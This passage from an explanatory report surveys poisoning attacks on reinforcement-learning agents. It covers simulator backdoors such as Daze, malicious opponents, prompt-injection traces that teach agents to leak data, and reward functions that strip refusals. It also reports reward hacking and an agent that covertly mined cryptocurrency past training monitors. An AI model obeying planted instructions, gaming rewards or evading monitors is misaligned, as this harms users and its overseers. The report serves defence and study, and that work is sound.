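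Among the environments that meet this condition, the attacker wants the one with the lowest cost:

cost = ( Σ [ C_r |R̂(s, a) − R(s, a)| + C_p Σ |P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ]^p )^(1/p)

The outer sum covers every state-action pair, and the inner sum covers every possible next state. C_r and C_p weight the changes to rewards and probabilities, respectively. If p is 1, the formula adds up all the changes. As p approaches infinity, the result depends only on the largest change.

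The experiments used C_r = 3 and C_p = 1. Attaching a reward of −4.1 to the safe route would have an attack cost of 12.3. Changing the route's probabilities would have an attack cost of only 0.91, because the chance of success falls by 0.456 and the chance of failure rises by the same amount. Changing probabilities is efficient here because the two final states differ so much in value.

Rakhsha and colleagues proved that the condition can be checked by comparing the target policy only with policies that differ from it in exactly one state. With two actions in each of 100 states, that means 100 comparisons instead of about 1.3 × 10³⁰.

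The reason is that the gap in score between the target and such a policy equals how often the agent visits the state where they differ, multiplied by how much worse the substituted action is there. If each substitution alone lowers the score, making several only adds more losses. The researchers also proved that the full margin ε carries over to policies with several substitutions.

### Leaving the target actions alone

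The attacker described so far alters the environment once, before training. Rakhsha and colleagues also studied an attacker who interferes at every step, replacing the true reward and next state with ones drawn from M̂. This attacker is penalized each time the agent takes an altered action. If M̂ changes any of the target actions, the penalties continue even after the agent has learned the target policy, because it keeps taking those actions.

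The solution is to search only for environments that leave the target actions unchanged. The attacker then pays only when the agent departs from the target policy. If p is 1 and there is a discount, the expected average obeys this limit:

average cost per step ≤ largest change × (number of steps off the target policy) / (total number of steps)

Suppose the delivery agent tries the safe route 200 times in its first 1,000 trips and 100 times in the next 9,000. If each try has a cost of 0.91, the average cost per trip is 0.18 after 1,000 trips and 0.027 after 10,000.

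The average keeps falling only if the agent explores less and less. In the researchers' simulations, it kept falling for a learning algorithm that did this, but levelled off for a Q-learning agent that explored at a constant rate.

An attacker who leaves the target actions unchanged has to make larger changes to the other actions. In the delivery example, an attacker free to alter both routes could lower the reward for "safe" by 2.05 and raise the reward for "risky" by 2.05, which halves the largest change. In the experiments, one-off attacks also required much larger changes when they left the target actions unchanged.

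Falsifying the outcome of an action that the agent then learns to avoid removes some of the most obvious evidence of an attack. The delivery agent learns to take the risky route, which succeeds half the time both in the altered simulator and on real roads, so the simulator's predictions look accurate. The can-collecting robot's attacker had instead falsified the outcome of the action the robot learned to take, and a few flat batteries in a real office would have exposed the error. A developer comparing a simulator with reality therefore has to test the actions that the trained agent avoids as well as the ones it chooses.

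### A chain of four states

Rakhsha and colleagues tested their attacks on a chain of four states, in which an agent can move left or right. A move works as intended 90% of the time and otherwise sends the agent to a random state. Two of the states give a reward of 0.5 per visit, one gives −0.5, and the researchers varied the reward in the fourth. The attacker wanted the agent to move right in every state. The discount factor was 0.99, and the researchers measured the size of each attack by the largest change it made to any state-action pair.

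Attacks that could change rewards worked at every margin tested, although larger margins required more manipulation. Attacks that could change only transitions were impossible above a margin of 0.75.

The delivery example helps explain this limit. If the two final states were worth 10 and 9 instead of 10 and 0, the actions would differ in value by only 0.9, even if one route always succeeded and the other always failed. Changing probabilities only affects which existing states the agent reaches, while an attacker can make a reward as large as necessary. In the chain, the attacker also could reduce the chance of a transition but not remove it.

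Changing rewards and transitions together could require a much smaller attack than changing either alone, where size is a weighted measure of both changes. The attacker can use whichever change is more efficient for each action, for example by making good next states less likely until that stops being efficient, then lowering the reward to make up the rest. How much smaller the attack is depends on the weights, and these experiments weighted a reward change of 1 three times as heavily as a total probability change of 1. The same pattern appeared in a navigation task with nine states.

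They also measured how long it took to calculate each attack:

| What the attacker may change | 4 states | 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 0.01 seconds | 0.61 seconds |
| Transitions only | 3.09 seconds | 127 seconds |
| Both, but not for target actions | 0.06 seconds | 1.27 seconds |
| Both, for any action | 8.35 seconds | 273 seconds |

The two fast problems are convex, so a standard solver can find the best solution. Rakhsha and colleagues solved the slow ones only approximately. None of these computations would delay an attacker much, but an agent that learns from camera images faces vastly more than 100 states. The researchers left large and continuous environments to future work.

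### Attackers who do not know the environment

An attacker who didn't write the simulator may not know its rules, and several researchers have tried to design attacks that don't need this knowledge. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that requires no initial knowledge of the environment or the learner and performs nearly as well as the best fully informed attack, though it changes only rewards.

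The attack in *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) changes the environment's transitions. The attacker develops a strategy on an agent whose workings are known, then uses it on one whose workings are unknown. According to *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, how much the agents explore affects how well the attack transfers. The attack in *Spiking Pitch Black* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2022) adds a component that infers what it can about an unknown learning system and adapts the attack to it.

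These attacks usually change the environment's settings rather than individual probabilities. *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the example of Cartpole, a standard task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. Changing the pole's length changes how the pole responds to every push.

Such a setting can also be physical. *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025) mentions a defender who decides whether to set up air defences while an opponent's drones are probing the area. The drones learn from real flights, but the defences they meet may not be there later.

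The same paper proposes choosing the false transition probabilities at random, which makes the attack harder to undo. If a developer sees a route succeed 45% of the time and knows that the attacker always halves the true rate, the developer can work out that the true rate is 90%. If the attacker picks the reduction at random, the developer can no longer work out the true rate from knowing the method.

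Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, removed the assumption that the attacker knows the rewards and transition probabilities. They object that *Spiking Pitch Black* gives no workable way to choose settings that produce the desired transitions. Their own attacker needs to know only which states can follow each action. With probability δ, the attacker replaces the true next state with a random one from that list:

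altered probability = (1 − δ) × true probability + δ / (number of reachable states)

The attacker uses the passing data to estimate how far each change moves the agent towards the target policy, then adjusts both δ and the false rewards as training continues. The agent can use any learning algorithm.

The replacement rule is simple, but it can only push probabilities towards equality. Applied to the safe route, it could reduce the chance of success from 90% to 50% but not to 4/9. At 50%, the two routes would be tied at 4.5, and the attacker would still have to cut the reward by 0.5 to get the desired margin.

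Li and colleagues tested the attack on one small maze. Each move carried a penalty of 1, and some squares carried a penalty of 5. A clean agent would have avoided those squares, but in five repeated experiments the poisoned agents learned to walk through them to the exit. Learning was easy in this test because the agent received a fresh record of every action in every state at each round. The researchers have not yet analysed whether the method always settles on a solution.

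This attack is data modification, although the paper calls it environment poisoning. The attacker leaves the maze unchanged and alters the rewards and next states before they reach the agent.

### Daze, an attack through a malicious simulator

The Daze attack, which Rathbun and colleagues introduced in 2026, plants a backdoor using only a simulator that the victim trains in. Robotics simulators often leave the rewards to the victim's code, so the attacker may not know what task the agent is learning.

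Daze relies on the fact that acting at random is a bad strategy for almost any task. The attacker adds a layer of code around an ordinary simulator, which works as follows:

1. Most of the time, the code passes the agent's actions to the simulator and returns the true next state.
2. Occasionally, it adds the trigger to the state that the agent sees.
3. If the agent responds with the attacker's target action, the code returns the same state without the trigger. The simulated world has not moved, so the agent can carry on as if nothing had happened.
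4. If the agent does anything else, the code "dazes" it. For several steps, the simulator carries out random actions in place of the agent's own, and the states it returns carry a mark such as added noise.
5. The agent then regains control.

Suppose an agent normally earns 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, so its discounted return is 10. If it responds to the trigger with the target action and earns nothing for one step, its return is 9. If it takes a different action and earns nothing during eight random steps, its return is 10 × 0.9⁸, or about 4.3. The agent therefore learns to take the target action, even though the attacker never changed a reward.

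In the experiments, the daze lasted eight steps for an agent in a game with a fixed list of actions. Robots choose actions from a continuous range, so their daze lasted longer the further the action was from the target. This difference gives the agent a hint about which way to adjust its action.

Rathbun and colleagues proved that the best policy in the altered simulator always takes the target action when the trigger appears and is also a best policy in the clean environment. The proof assumes that random actions are never part of a best policy. An agent that has learned perfectly therefore performs no worse in ordinary use, so its performance there would not reveal the attack.

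Daze replaces the agent's action with another, as an intruder on the connection between agent and simulator might. It is environment manipulation because the attacker changed the simulator. The simulator's log will match the agent's unless the simulator also records which action it carried out.

### How well Daze worked

The researchers tested Daze on simulated robots in MuJoCo and on Atari games. For the robots, an attack succeeded if every part of the agent's action was within 0.2 of the target on a scale from −1 to 1. For the games, the success rate is the probability that the agent chose the exact target action. Returns are total rewards earned without the trigger, and the figures are averages over five training runs.

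| Task | Steps with trigger | Dazed steps | Success rate | Normal return, poisoned agent | Normal return, clean agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah (two-legged runner) | 1% | 2.0% | 92.4% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper (one-legged jumper) | 1% | 0.3% | 94.1% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 1% | 0.19% | 98.5% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Q\*bert | 0.3% | 0.12% | 99.3% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
| Frogger | 0.3% | 0.23% | 99.9% | 480 | 380 |
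| Pacman | 0.3% | 0.18% | 99.4% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 0.3% | 0.19% | 97.6% | 466 | 477 |

The poisoned agents earned about as much reward as clean ones, and the differences were at most about as large as the ordinary variation in results. On the simulated robots, adapted versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets succeeded at most 65.5% of the time, even though these attacks could read and change rewards.

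The reported poisoning rate is the share of steps with the trigger, which was 1% for Half Cheetah. The altered code was running in about 3% of steps.

The MuJoCo results also depend on an artificial trigger. The researchers added a number to the agent's observations to flag triggered and dazed states. They did this to compare the attacks rather than the design of the trigger, but an agent can recognise a flag much more easily than an object in a camera image. A developer might also notice the unexplained input. These tests therefore show that the punishment works, but not that a robot would recognise a realistic trigger. In the Atari tests, the trigger was a small checkerboard in the corner of the screen, which the agent had to pick out from the image.

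Poisoning more steps did not always make the attack more successful. In Hopper, raising the share of triggered steps from 0.5% to 2% reduced the success rate from 94.1% to 85.8%. The length of the daze mattered more. With 1% of steps triggered, the success rate rose from 40.3% with the shortest daze to 95.6% with one sixteen times as long.

Daze's success rate also depended on the training algorithm. Most of the tests used proximal policy optimisation, but on the same three robot tasks Daze did even better against the TD3 algorithm, with success rates of at least 99.5%. Against a deep Q-network, which learns from a replay buffer, it succeeded 74.1% of the time in Breakout at a rate of 0.3% and 90.1% at 1%.

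### From the simulator to real robots

Rathbun and colleagues then trained agents in simulation and moved them to real robots. In one task, a wheeled robot had to wait at a crossing until another robot had passed. In the other, a larger robot had to carry a ball on a plate to a table three metres away. Both robots used depth cameras, and the trigger was a plus-shaped object in front of the camera. For the physical tests, the researchers hung a foam one from the ceiling.

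In simulation, the attack succeeded 92.3% of the time in the crossing task and 93.2% in the ball task. The attacked agent's normal return was 5% lower than a clean agent's in the crossing task and 11% lower in the ball task.

The real robots completed their tasks when the foam was absent. With it in view, the first robot began to stop, then drove on and hit the other one. The second spun to the left, crashed into a wall and dropped the ball. The researchers describe this as the first backdoor to carry over from a simulator to real robots. They published videos and speed measurements but no success rate for the physical tests, so the tests show that the attack can work but not how reliably. They also built the rooms to look like the simulation, with plain walls to hide the background.

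Daze may be hard to notice during training because it resembles a standard technique called domain randomisation. To prepare robots for the real world, developers often add random noise to the simulated images and random changes to the actions. An attacker could pass off the trigger and the dazed steps as part of this randomisation. Developers can't compare the agent's experience with clean data if all their data came from the malicious simulator. For now, the researchers recommend using simulators whose code the developer can inspect, but warn that inspection may miss the attack.

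### Poisoning through another agent's behaviour

Many agents train alongside other agents, such as opponents in a game or cars on a road. The learning agent does not directly control the others, so they are part of its environment. An attacker who controls one of them can therefore manipulate the environment using only legal moves.

*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) studies how much an attacker can teach in this way. In its simplest example, one agent chooses A or B, and the victim chooses A, B or "pass". The victim earns 1 for matching the other agent, a smaller reward r for passing, and 0 otherwise. The other agent normally chooses A every time, so the victim learns to choose A too.

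The attacker wants the victim to pass, and can achieve this only by making the other agent unpredictable. Suppose the reward for passing, r, is 0.7 and passing has to be better than A and B by at least 0.1. Then neither A nor B may earn the victim more than 0.6 on average. The smallest change that meets this limit is to make the other agent choose B 40% of the time.

If r were only 0.55, no behaviour would work, because one of the two choices always matches at least half the time. An attacker who controlled the rewards could raise the one for passing to 1.1.

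Mohammadi and colleagues proved that deciding whether an attacker can teach a given policy through another agent is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly as the problem grows. Attacks that can set rewards without limit are always possible, although the paper notes that this may not hold if the developer restricts rewards to a fixed range. The hardness result offers only modest protection, since an attacker needs to solve only one case.

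One of the paper's tests used a simulated warehouse, where the victim decided how much stock to buy and the attacker controlled customer demand, which was normally random. The attacker wanted the victim to top up its stock to seven items and never go above that. The paper's search method found patterns of demand that taught this policy while changing customers' behaviour less than simpler methods did. The attack was harder when the attacker had only partial influence over demand. A rival firm might gain partial influence over a real shop's demand by placing misleading orders.

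### A downloaded opponent that plants a backdoor

Developers often download trained agents to use as opponents or partners. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used such an agent to plant a backdoor in a victim agent. Their malicious opponent sees only what any opponent would, and can't change the victim's observations, rewards or code.

During training, the opponent usually plays to win. Occasionally it performs the trigger, which is to do nothing for four steps in a row. It then uses a separate model to infer the victim's actions from changes on the screen. If the victim also does nothing for four steps, the opponent starts losing on purpose until it has given away a set amount of reward. Otherwise, it resumes normal play. The victim learns that standing still after the trigger leads to easy points.

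The researchers tested this on three two-player Atari games. The success rate is the share of randomly timed triggers that made the trained victim perform the planned actions. Some victims could see only the last ten screens, while others had networks with longer memory. The last two columns give the score for the victims with longer memory, first without the trigger and then when the opponent spent 30% of its steps performing it.

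| Game and algorithm | Success rate, last ten screens | Success rate, longer memory | Score without trigger | Score with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, proximal policy optimisation | 34.4% | 48.0% | 14.1 | 3.7 |
| Pong, deep Q-network | 31.4% | 39.0% | 14.0 | 5.5 |
| Surround, proximal policy optimisation | 67.3% | 83.2% | 9.0 | 0.7 |
| Surround, deep Q-network | 53.4% | 84.4% | 9.3 | 1.3 |
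| Boxing, proximal policy optimisation | 35.0% | 91.3% | 82.6 | 13.1 |
| Boxing, deep Q-network | 33.8% | 86.5% | 80.5 | 27.4 |

Memory helps the attack because the reward comes some time after the actions that earned it. The type of game also matters, since a Pong player can do well while paying little attention to the opponent, but a boxer has to react to every move.

In all these tests, the opponent was set to start a trigger 3% of the time. This figure excludes the steps in which the opponent then lost on purpose, so the attack took up a larger share of training.

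Liu and colleagues argue that a developer would struggle to notice the attack because the victim's training curves look normal, but their results for Pong are less clear. For victims that saw only the last ten screens, the score without the trigger fell from 18.9 after clean training to 15.3 at the 3% setting and 12.2 at 5%. A developer could have spotted the difference by also training against a trusted opponent, but without that comparison might have accepted the lower score.

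Further training against honest opponents removed little of the backdoor. After 128,000 extra steps in Surround, the success rate had only fallen from 83.2% to 69.5%. Training against a variety of opponents from the start did not prevent the attack either.

A practical weakness of the attack is that the malicious opponent needs extra code. It has to count the reward it has given away and switch between playing to win and playing to lose, which an ordinary neural network can't do by itself. A developer could therefore block this version by accepting only the weights of a standard network and running them with trusted software. Liu and colleagues suggest that future attackers may find a way to hide the counting and switching inside the network.

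## Poisoned web pages, tools and tasks in the training of language-model agents

A language-model agent trains in an environment made mostly of text, unlike a robot, whose simulator calculates what happens after each movement. An attacker can therefore sometimes manipulate the agent's environment just by adding a paragraph to a web page.

### What the environment contains

Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025) defines an agent's environment as everything it needs to perform a task, including tools and login credentials. Each task pairs a written request with a checker, usually called a grader in the industry. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for the research group Epoch AI, and they describe a copy of a holiday-rental website as an example. The agent might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city for certain dates. It reads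 a text version of each page, clicks links and types into boxes, and the checker scores its final answer.

An attacker could interfere with any part of such an environment:

| Part | In the rental example | What an attacker could do |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Listings and guests' reviews | Hide instructions to the agent in a listing |
| Tool outputs | Replies from a currency converter | Add instructions to a reply |
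| Files | A saved itinerary | Plant false information |
| Task descriptions | The request for a cheap flat | Attach a harmful request to an ordinary one |
| Checker | The program that scores the answer | Give points for the wrong behaviour |

If we describe the training as a Markov decision process, pages, tools and files affect which state follows an action, and a task description sets the agent's starting state.

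A single task can involve a lot of text to review. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a benchmark task from the start-up in which the agent had to work through 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes. The company's chief executive estimates that its environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training.

### Who supplies the environments

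AI developers build some environments themselves and buy others from a growing number of specialists. The chief executive of Halluminate, which simulates financial work, told Shao that four of the top five American developers of closed models are paying customers. Palazzolo reports, in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, that developers also pay start-ups to copy popular apps such as Salesforce and Excel, and names Fleet as one company that has benefited. Other suppliers include Plato (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*) and Bespoke Labs (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

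Companies that used to sell mainly human-labelled data, such as Mercor and Surge, have entered the same market. Scale AI wrote in February 2026 that nearly half of its new data-training projects involved reinforcement-learning environments.

Other environments are public. According to Prime Intellect's *Own Your Intelligence*, the company's hub offers more than 2,500 environments from its community. Prime Intellect has used community environments to train its own model, INTELLECT-3. Meta and Hugging Face announced a similar hub in October 2025.

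Several features of this market could help an attacker. Exclusive rights to an environment cost four or five times as much as shared ones, according to Barber and Denain. Suppliers therefore sell some environments to several developers, and one altered copy could reach them all. Suppliers also rely on contractors to write tasks, and the people interviewed described quality control as a major obstacle to growth, so a dishonest contractor might get a few bad tasks through.

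Some customers train an agent in an environment by reinforcement learning, while others record successful attempts and fine-tune another model on the traces. Poison works differently in the two cases, and the supplier often doesn't know how its customers will use the environment.

### Misleading the teacher

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert and colleagues poisoned a student model's training data without having access to it. They doctored the pages and tools that a teacher agent used while it recorded traces. The attack works as follows:

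1. The attacker plants text in a web page or a tool's reply. The text contains a trigger and instructions addressed to AI agents.
2. The teacher reads the text, obeys it and sends private information to the attacker's server. It then carries on with its task.
3. The trace passes the developer's quality filters and enters the training data.
4. The developer fine-tunes a smaller student model on the traces.
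5. When the student meets the planted text after release, it sends information to the attacker too.

The attacker has to know which actions an agent in that environment can take, because the software would reject any others, but that information is usually public. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about either model's weights.

In the shop test, the planted text was in the reply from a tool that appeared to log compliance checks. In the web test, it was in a part of the page that human visitors couldn't see.

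The web traces had to pass two filters. Hundreds of "explorer" agents first browsed websites without a set goal. After every four steps, a second model read a summary of what an explorer had done and named a goal that would explain it. A third model scored how well the trace fit that goal, and the developer kept only traces with high scores.

These filters can miss a leak because it adds a step without disrupting the rest of the trace. An attack that stops the agent from completing its task is easier to filter out. Boisvert and colleagues used directly poisoned examples to teach a web agent to visit the attacker's site. The agent visited the site in 69% of tests but completed only 5% of its tasks. A filter that kept only successful traces would probably have removed most examples of that behaviour.

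An attack counted as successful if the student sent data to the attacker's address during a test task.

| | Shop | Web |
|---|---|---|
| Student model | Qwen 2.5, 7 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters |
| Training examples | 4,000 | 54,000 |
| Poisoned examples | 200 (5%) | 1,242 (2.3%) |
| Attack success before fine-tuning | 17% | 41% |
| Attack success after fine-tuning | 100% | 91.65% |
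| Tasks completed before fine-tuning | 22.6% | 0.6% |
| Tasks completed after fine-tuning | 43.8% | 16.3% |

The shop agent completed about as many tasks as one fine-tuned on clean traces (41.7%), so its performance gave no sign of the attack. Most of the screening models the researchers tried also missed the poisoned traces.

The web result assumes an attacker with considerable reach, because the researchers used software to insert the planted text into pages as the explorers visited them. An attacker with only one website would have to wait for explorers to arrive, and the attack needed at least 225 examples to have any effect in the test of directly poisoned web data.

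A poisoned environment may also affect how a model behaves on tasks that the environment doesn't simulate. After training on directly poisoned shop traces, again at a rate of 5%, the 7-billion-parameter model leaked data in 82% of airline-booking tests, compared with 1% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

### Whether this is more than prompt injection

Boisvert and colleagues ask whether their attack is just prompt injection. In the final test, the student reads the same planted text as the teacher did, including the instructions, so it may leak data simply by following them.

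They answer that the student obeyed the text much less often before fine-tuning, in 17% of shop tests and 41% of web tests. They add that a page which misleads the teacher once can change how the student behaves whenever it sees similar text.

The paper doesn't report how often a student trained on clean traces carried out the same planted instructions. This control matters because fine-tuning also made the student better at using its tools, as the rise in completed tasks shows, and that alone might have made it more likely to carry them out. If a student trained on clean traces did so 60% of the time in the shop, for example, the poisoned traces would account for 40 percentage points of the increase and not the full 83.

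It is also unclear whether the student learned a backdoor that works without instructions. The paper represents the doctored observation as (o, t, j), where o is the ordinary content of the page, t is the trigger and j is the injected instructions. In the experiment, the whole injected text served as the trigger. To test whether the trigger works alone, the researchers would have to show the student t without j.

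The directly poisoned traces make such a backdoor plausible, because their trigger worked almost every time even though it contained no instructions. But the student learned from those traces to act on the trigger alone. A student that always saw the trigger and the instructions together might not act on either alone.

The experiment supports the narrower claim that a student trained on these traces obeys a prompt injection the original model usually resisted. The attacker gains little from this unless they can get the finished agent to read the same text.

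### How an honest checker can reward harm

The student model in *Malice in Agentland* learned by imitation, whereas Guo and colleagues planted their backdoor during reinforcement learning. They used 200 tasks, each of which paired a harmful request with a problem to be scored by a checker they had not tampered with.

A long introduction to each poisoned task served as the trigger. It contained instructions to decide at random whether to accept or refuse a harmful request, and worked examples in which a refusal ended the answer before the problem was solved. A model that followed the examples could therefore earn the reward only by accepting.

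Training used group relative policy optimisation, which scores each attempt at a task against the others by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts, the number used in the study. Two answer the harmful request and solve the problem, earning 1 each, while the other six refuse and earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each harmful attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each refusal about −0.6. Training makes the harmful answers more likely and the refusals less likely, so more of the next eight attempts will probably be harmful.

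If the model refused in all eight attempts, the rewards would be equal and it would learn nothing from them. The attacker therefore needs tasks on which the model sometimes complies. Guo and colleagues tried candidate tasks on several Llama 3 models and kept those on which the models could both solve the problem and answer the harmful request, but did so inconsistently. On one standard set of harmful requests, the attack succeeded 59% of the time with both selection steps, 42.6% without the preference for inconsistent results, and 9.3% without the check for successful attempts.

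The researchers poisoned five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using mathematics, science and programming tasks. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models gave harmful answers to 60.5% to 76.3% of harmful requests, compared with 10.7% to 25.8% for models trained only on clean tasks. The clean models had also been through reinforcement learning before they saw the trigger, so they serve as a control that the shop and web tests lacked.

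The clean training sets held 8,000, 13,000 and 10,000 tasks, so the 200 poisoned tasks made up 1.5% to 2.4% of the total. The same number of poisoned tasks worked about equally well in larger and smaller training sets. At the prices that Barber and Denain report, $200 to $2,000 per task, 200 tasks would cost $40,000 to $400,000. Contracts of that size are common in this market, so an attacker could be paid to supply the poisoned tasks.

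The attack's weak point is its trigger, a long set of instructions that Guo and colleagues acknowledge is easier to detect than the short triggers used in supervised fine-tuning.

This attack lies between injection and environment manipulation. As with any injection, a developer who finds the 200 tasks can restore the original set by deleting them. But those tasks contain only questions and correct solutions, and the model produces the harmful answers itself, as an agent does in a doctored simulator. Adding tasks also changes the mix of states in which training begins, although the checker and the tools stay the same.

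### A customer who writes the reward function

Some companies sell reinforcement learning as a service. The customer supplies the tasks and the reward function, and the provider runs the model and updates its weights. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) showed that a customer could use such a service to remove a model's refusals for as little as $20.

They tested the attack on Tinker, a commercial training service. Their tasks were harmful requests from a public data set, and their reward function used another model to give more harmful answers higher scores. After this training, an open OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters scored much higher for harmfulness on three sets of requests, as judged by a separate model:

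| Test requests | Harmfulness before training | Harmfulness after training |
|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 5.3 | 53.0 |
| AdvBench | 0.2 | 67.7 |
| HarmBench | 0.3 | 79.2 |

The training requests came from BeaverTails, so the other two tests show that the damage spread to requests from other sources. The reward function scored only the model's final answers, but the model also went from planning a refusal to planning how to help in its written reasoning.

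The attack also worked when most of the training tasks were harmless. In tests on the researchers' own computers, about 20% of the tasks were harmful and the rest were ordinary agent tasks. After this training, small models had harmfulness scores between 28.6 and 61.1, depending on the model and the ordinary tasks used. Larger models were less affected. In one comparison, a model with 2 billion parameters scored 37.1 and one with 8 billion scored 11.2.

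For the provider, this is environment manipulation. The provider has exact records of what the model wrote and the reward it received, but the customer designed the rewards to teach harmful behaviour. Unlike a developer whose simulator has been altered, the provider has no legitimate version of the environment to compare with the customer's.

The provider can test the reward function instead. Huang and colleagues propose secretly replacing some of the model's answers with openly harmful ones, then calculating:

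reward divergence = average reward for the planted answers − average reward for the model's own answers

If the result is zero or more, the provider reverses the sign of the rewards for that task, which trains the model away from the answers the customer prefers. Across three kinds of ordinary task, this reduced the average harmfulness score from 49.7 to 14.5 and left performance on those tasks almost unchanged.

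A customer who knows about the test could give the highest-scoring answers a reward of zero, hoping they are the planted ones. But this also removes the reward from some of the model's own harmful answers, which interferes with the attack. In the researchers' experiments, this tactic did not get around the defence effectively.

### Copying a trace and earning a reward

A model trained by imitation learns to reproduce whatever the trace contains, whether or not it helped with the task. To learn a behaviour through reinforcement learning, the model has to produce it and earn more reward than it does with other attempts. Guo and colleagues compared the two methods on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The last column gives the average for harmful agent tasks and risky programming tasks, which were unlike the poisoned examples.

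| Training method | Poisoned examples | Success on similar requests | Success on different tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoned training | 0 | 13.9% | 21.7% |
| Imitation | 50 | 67.4% | 27.4% |
| Imitation | 200 | 78.8% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 200 | 68.9% | 81.9% |

Imitation needed only a quarter as many examples as reinforcement learning to reach about the same success rate on similar requests, but reinforcement learning spread the behaviour much further. Although these results come from one small model, they suggest that a backdoor planted by reinforcement learning may appear in situations the attacker never prepared for.

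Boisvert and colleagues tested doctored pages and tools only on student models that learned by imitation, while the attacks in *Bait* used reinforcement learning throughout. The attack by Lai and colleagues used both methods. Imitation taught the model to query an attacker's server, and clean reinforcement learning strengthened the habit.

None of these studies tested whether a doctored page can plant a backdoor in an agent during reinforcement learning. The shop attack would probably work poorly for this, because leaking a customer's details doesn't affect the agent's reward. A page or tool that helped only the agents that obeyed it would be more dangerous, because obeying would earn more reward, as querying the attacker's server did.

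### Flaws that nobody planted

A model can learn bad behaviour from a faulty checker even when there is no attacker. In reward hacking, the model finds a way to score well without doing the task properly. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality in an environment. One interviewee described models that looked up a solution, or that fixed a bug by finding the fix in later versions of the code, which the developer had left in the files.

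The training algorithm treats a planted flaw and an accidental one the same way. Suppose Brightwell, the fictional kitchen shop, buys a checker that gives full marks whenever a simulated customer leaves satisfied. The agent may learn to refund everyone, including customers who have no right to a refund. If the supplier overlooked the problem, this is reward hacking. It is poisoning if someone at the supplier designed the checker to reward refunds so that they could later claim some, though the replay buffer would look the same in both cases.

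Brightwell would have to look elsewhere for signs of intent, such as who wrote the rule, whether they changed it after testing, and whether the learned behaviour benefits anyone in particular. A flaw that works only for one brand or one account number is more suspicious than one that rewards every refund. Brightwell can repair an honest mistake and retrain the agent, but evidence of sabotage would be a reason to inspect everything else from the same supplier.

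Lai and colleagues cite two real cases in which reinforcement learning produced unwanted behaviour without an attacker. During training, Alibaba's ROME agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and diverted processors to mine cryptocurrency. The company's training monitors missed this, but firewall alerts revealed it. In what became known as the "goblin" episode, OpenAI traced an odd habit in a released model to a reward signal that had gone unnoticed during training.

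None of the studies of poisoned agent environments reports a case outside an experiment. The attack on Tinker used a live commercial service, but the researchers carried it out themselves.

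## How to check for each strategy and limit the damage

Checking for poison means comparing suspect data or a suspect environment with a reference the attacker couldn't reach. Reviewers compare a modified record with an earlier copy, an injected record with the rest of the data, and a manipulated environment with another environment.

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* lists four things a defence may need: the training data, a separate set of clean data, control of the training process, and access to the model's parameters. Few developers have all four. A company that buys a finished model may never see its training data, and a company that trains its model in somebody else's simulator may have no clean data.

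| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signed copies | Changes after the first hash or signature | Poison present from the start |
| Limits on each source | One contributor with many bad records | Contributors who cooperate or use several accounts |
| Deduplication | The same text injected many times | Poison in many different wordings |
| Outlier filters | Records that differ measurably from the rest | Very rare poison, or poison that resembles ordinary data |
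| A second annotator | False labels | Clean-label attacks |
| Code review and a second simulator | False rewards and transition probabilities | Flaws that both simulators share |
| Fixed copies of web pages and tools | Changes after the copying date | Poison already in the copy |

### Why a good score proves little

Testing the finished model on ordinary tasks is the easiest check, but no number of these tests will reveal a backdoor unless one happens to include the trigger. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter agents, after all their training, got the first token of a command right 67.2% of the time and the whole command right 11.5% of the time, compared with 64.6% and 11.9% for a clean agent.

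The training inputs make better tests for a model fine-tuned on a small data set. If the model learned a backdoor by imitation, some of those inputs contain the trigger. The developer can run the finished model on them and look for actions that the task didn't require.

A developer can also examine the model's weights. Boisvert and colleagues tested a detector called Watch the Weights on backdoored agents. It finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the weights, then flags any task that produces unusual activity along them. The detector flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and 100% of harmless web tasks. The researchers attribute these false alarms to the clean data they used to define normal activity, which differed from the test tasks. A developer would need clean data that closely match the agent's real work.

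### Hashes, signatures and provenance

To detect modification, the developer computes a hash for each file on arrival, stores the hashes elsewhere and computes them again just before training. If a hash differs, the file has changed. An intruder who can write to both the files and the stored hashes could update the hashes to match, so the developer should also sign the list of hashes digitally. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a digital signature, which anyone can then verify. A signed snapshot is a fixed copy of a data set with such a signature.

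A valid signature shows only that the data haven't changed since the publisher signed them, so it would not have exposed the invented posts on Stack Exchange.

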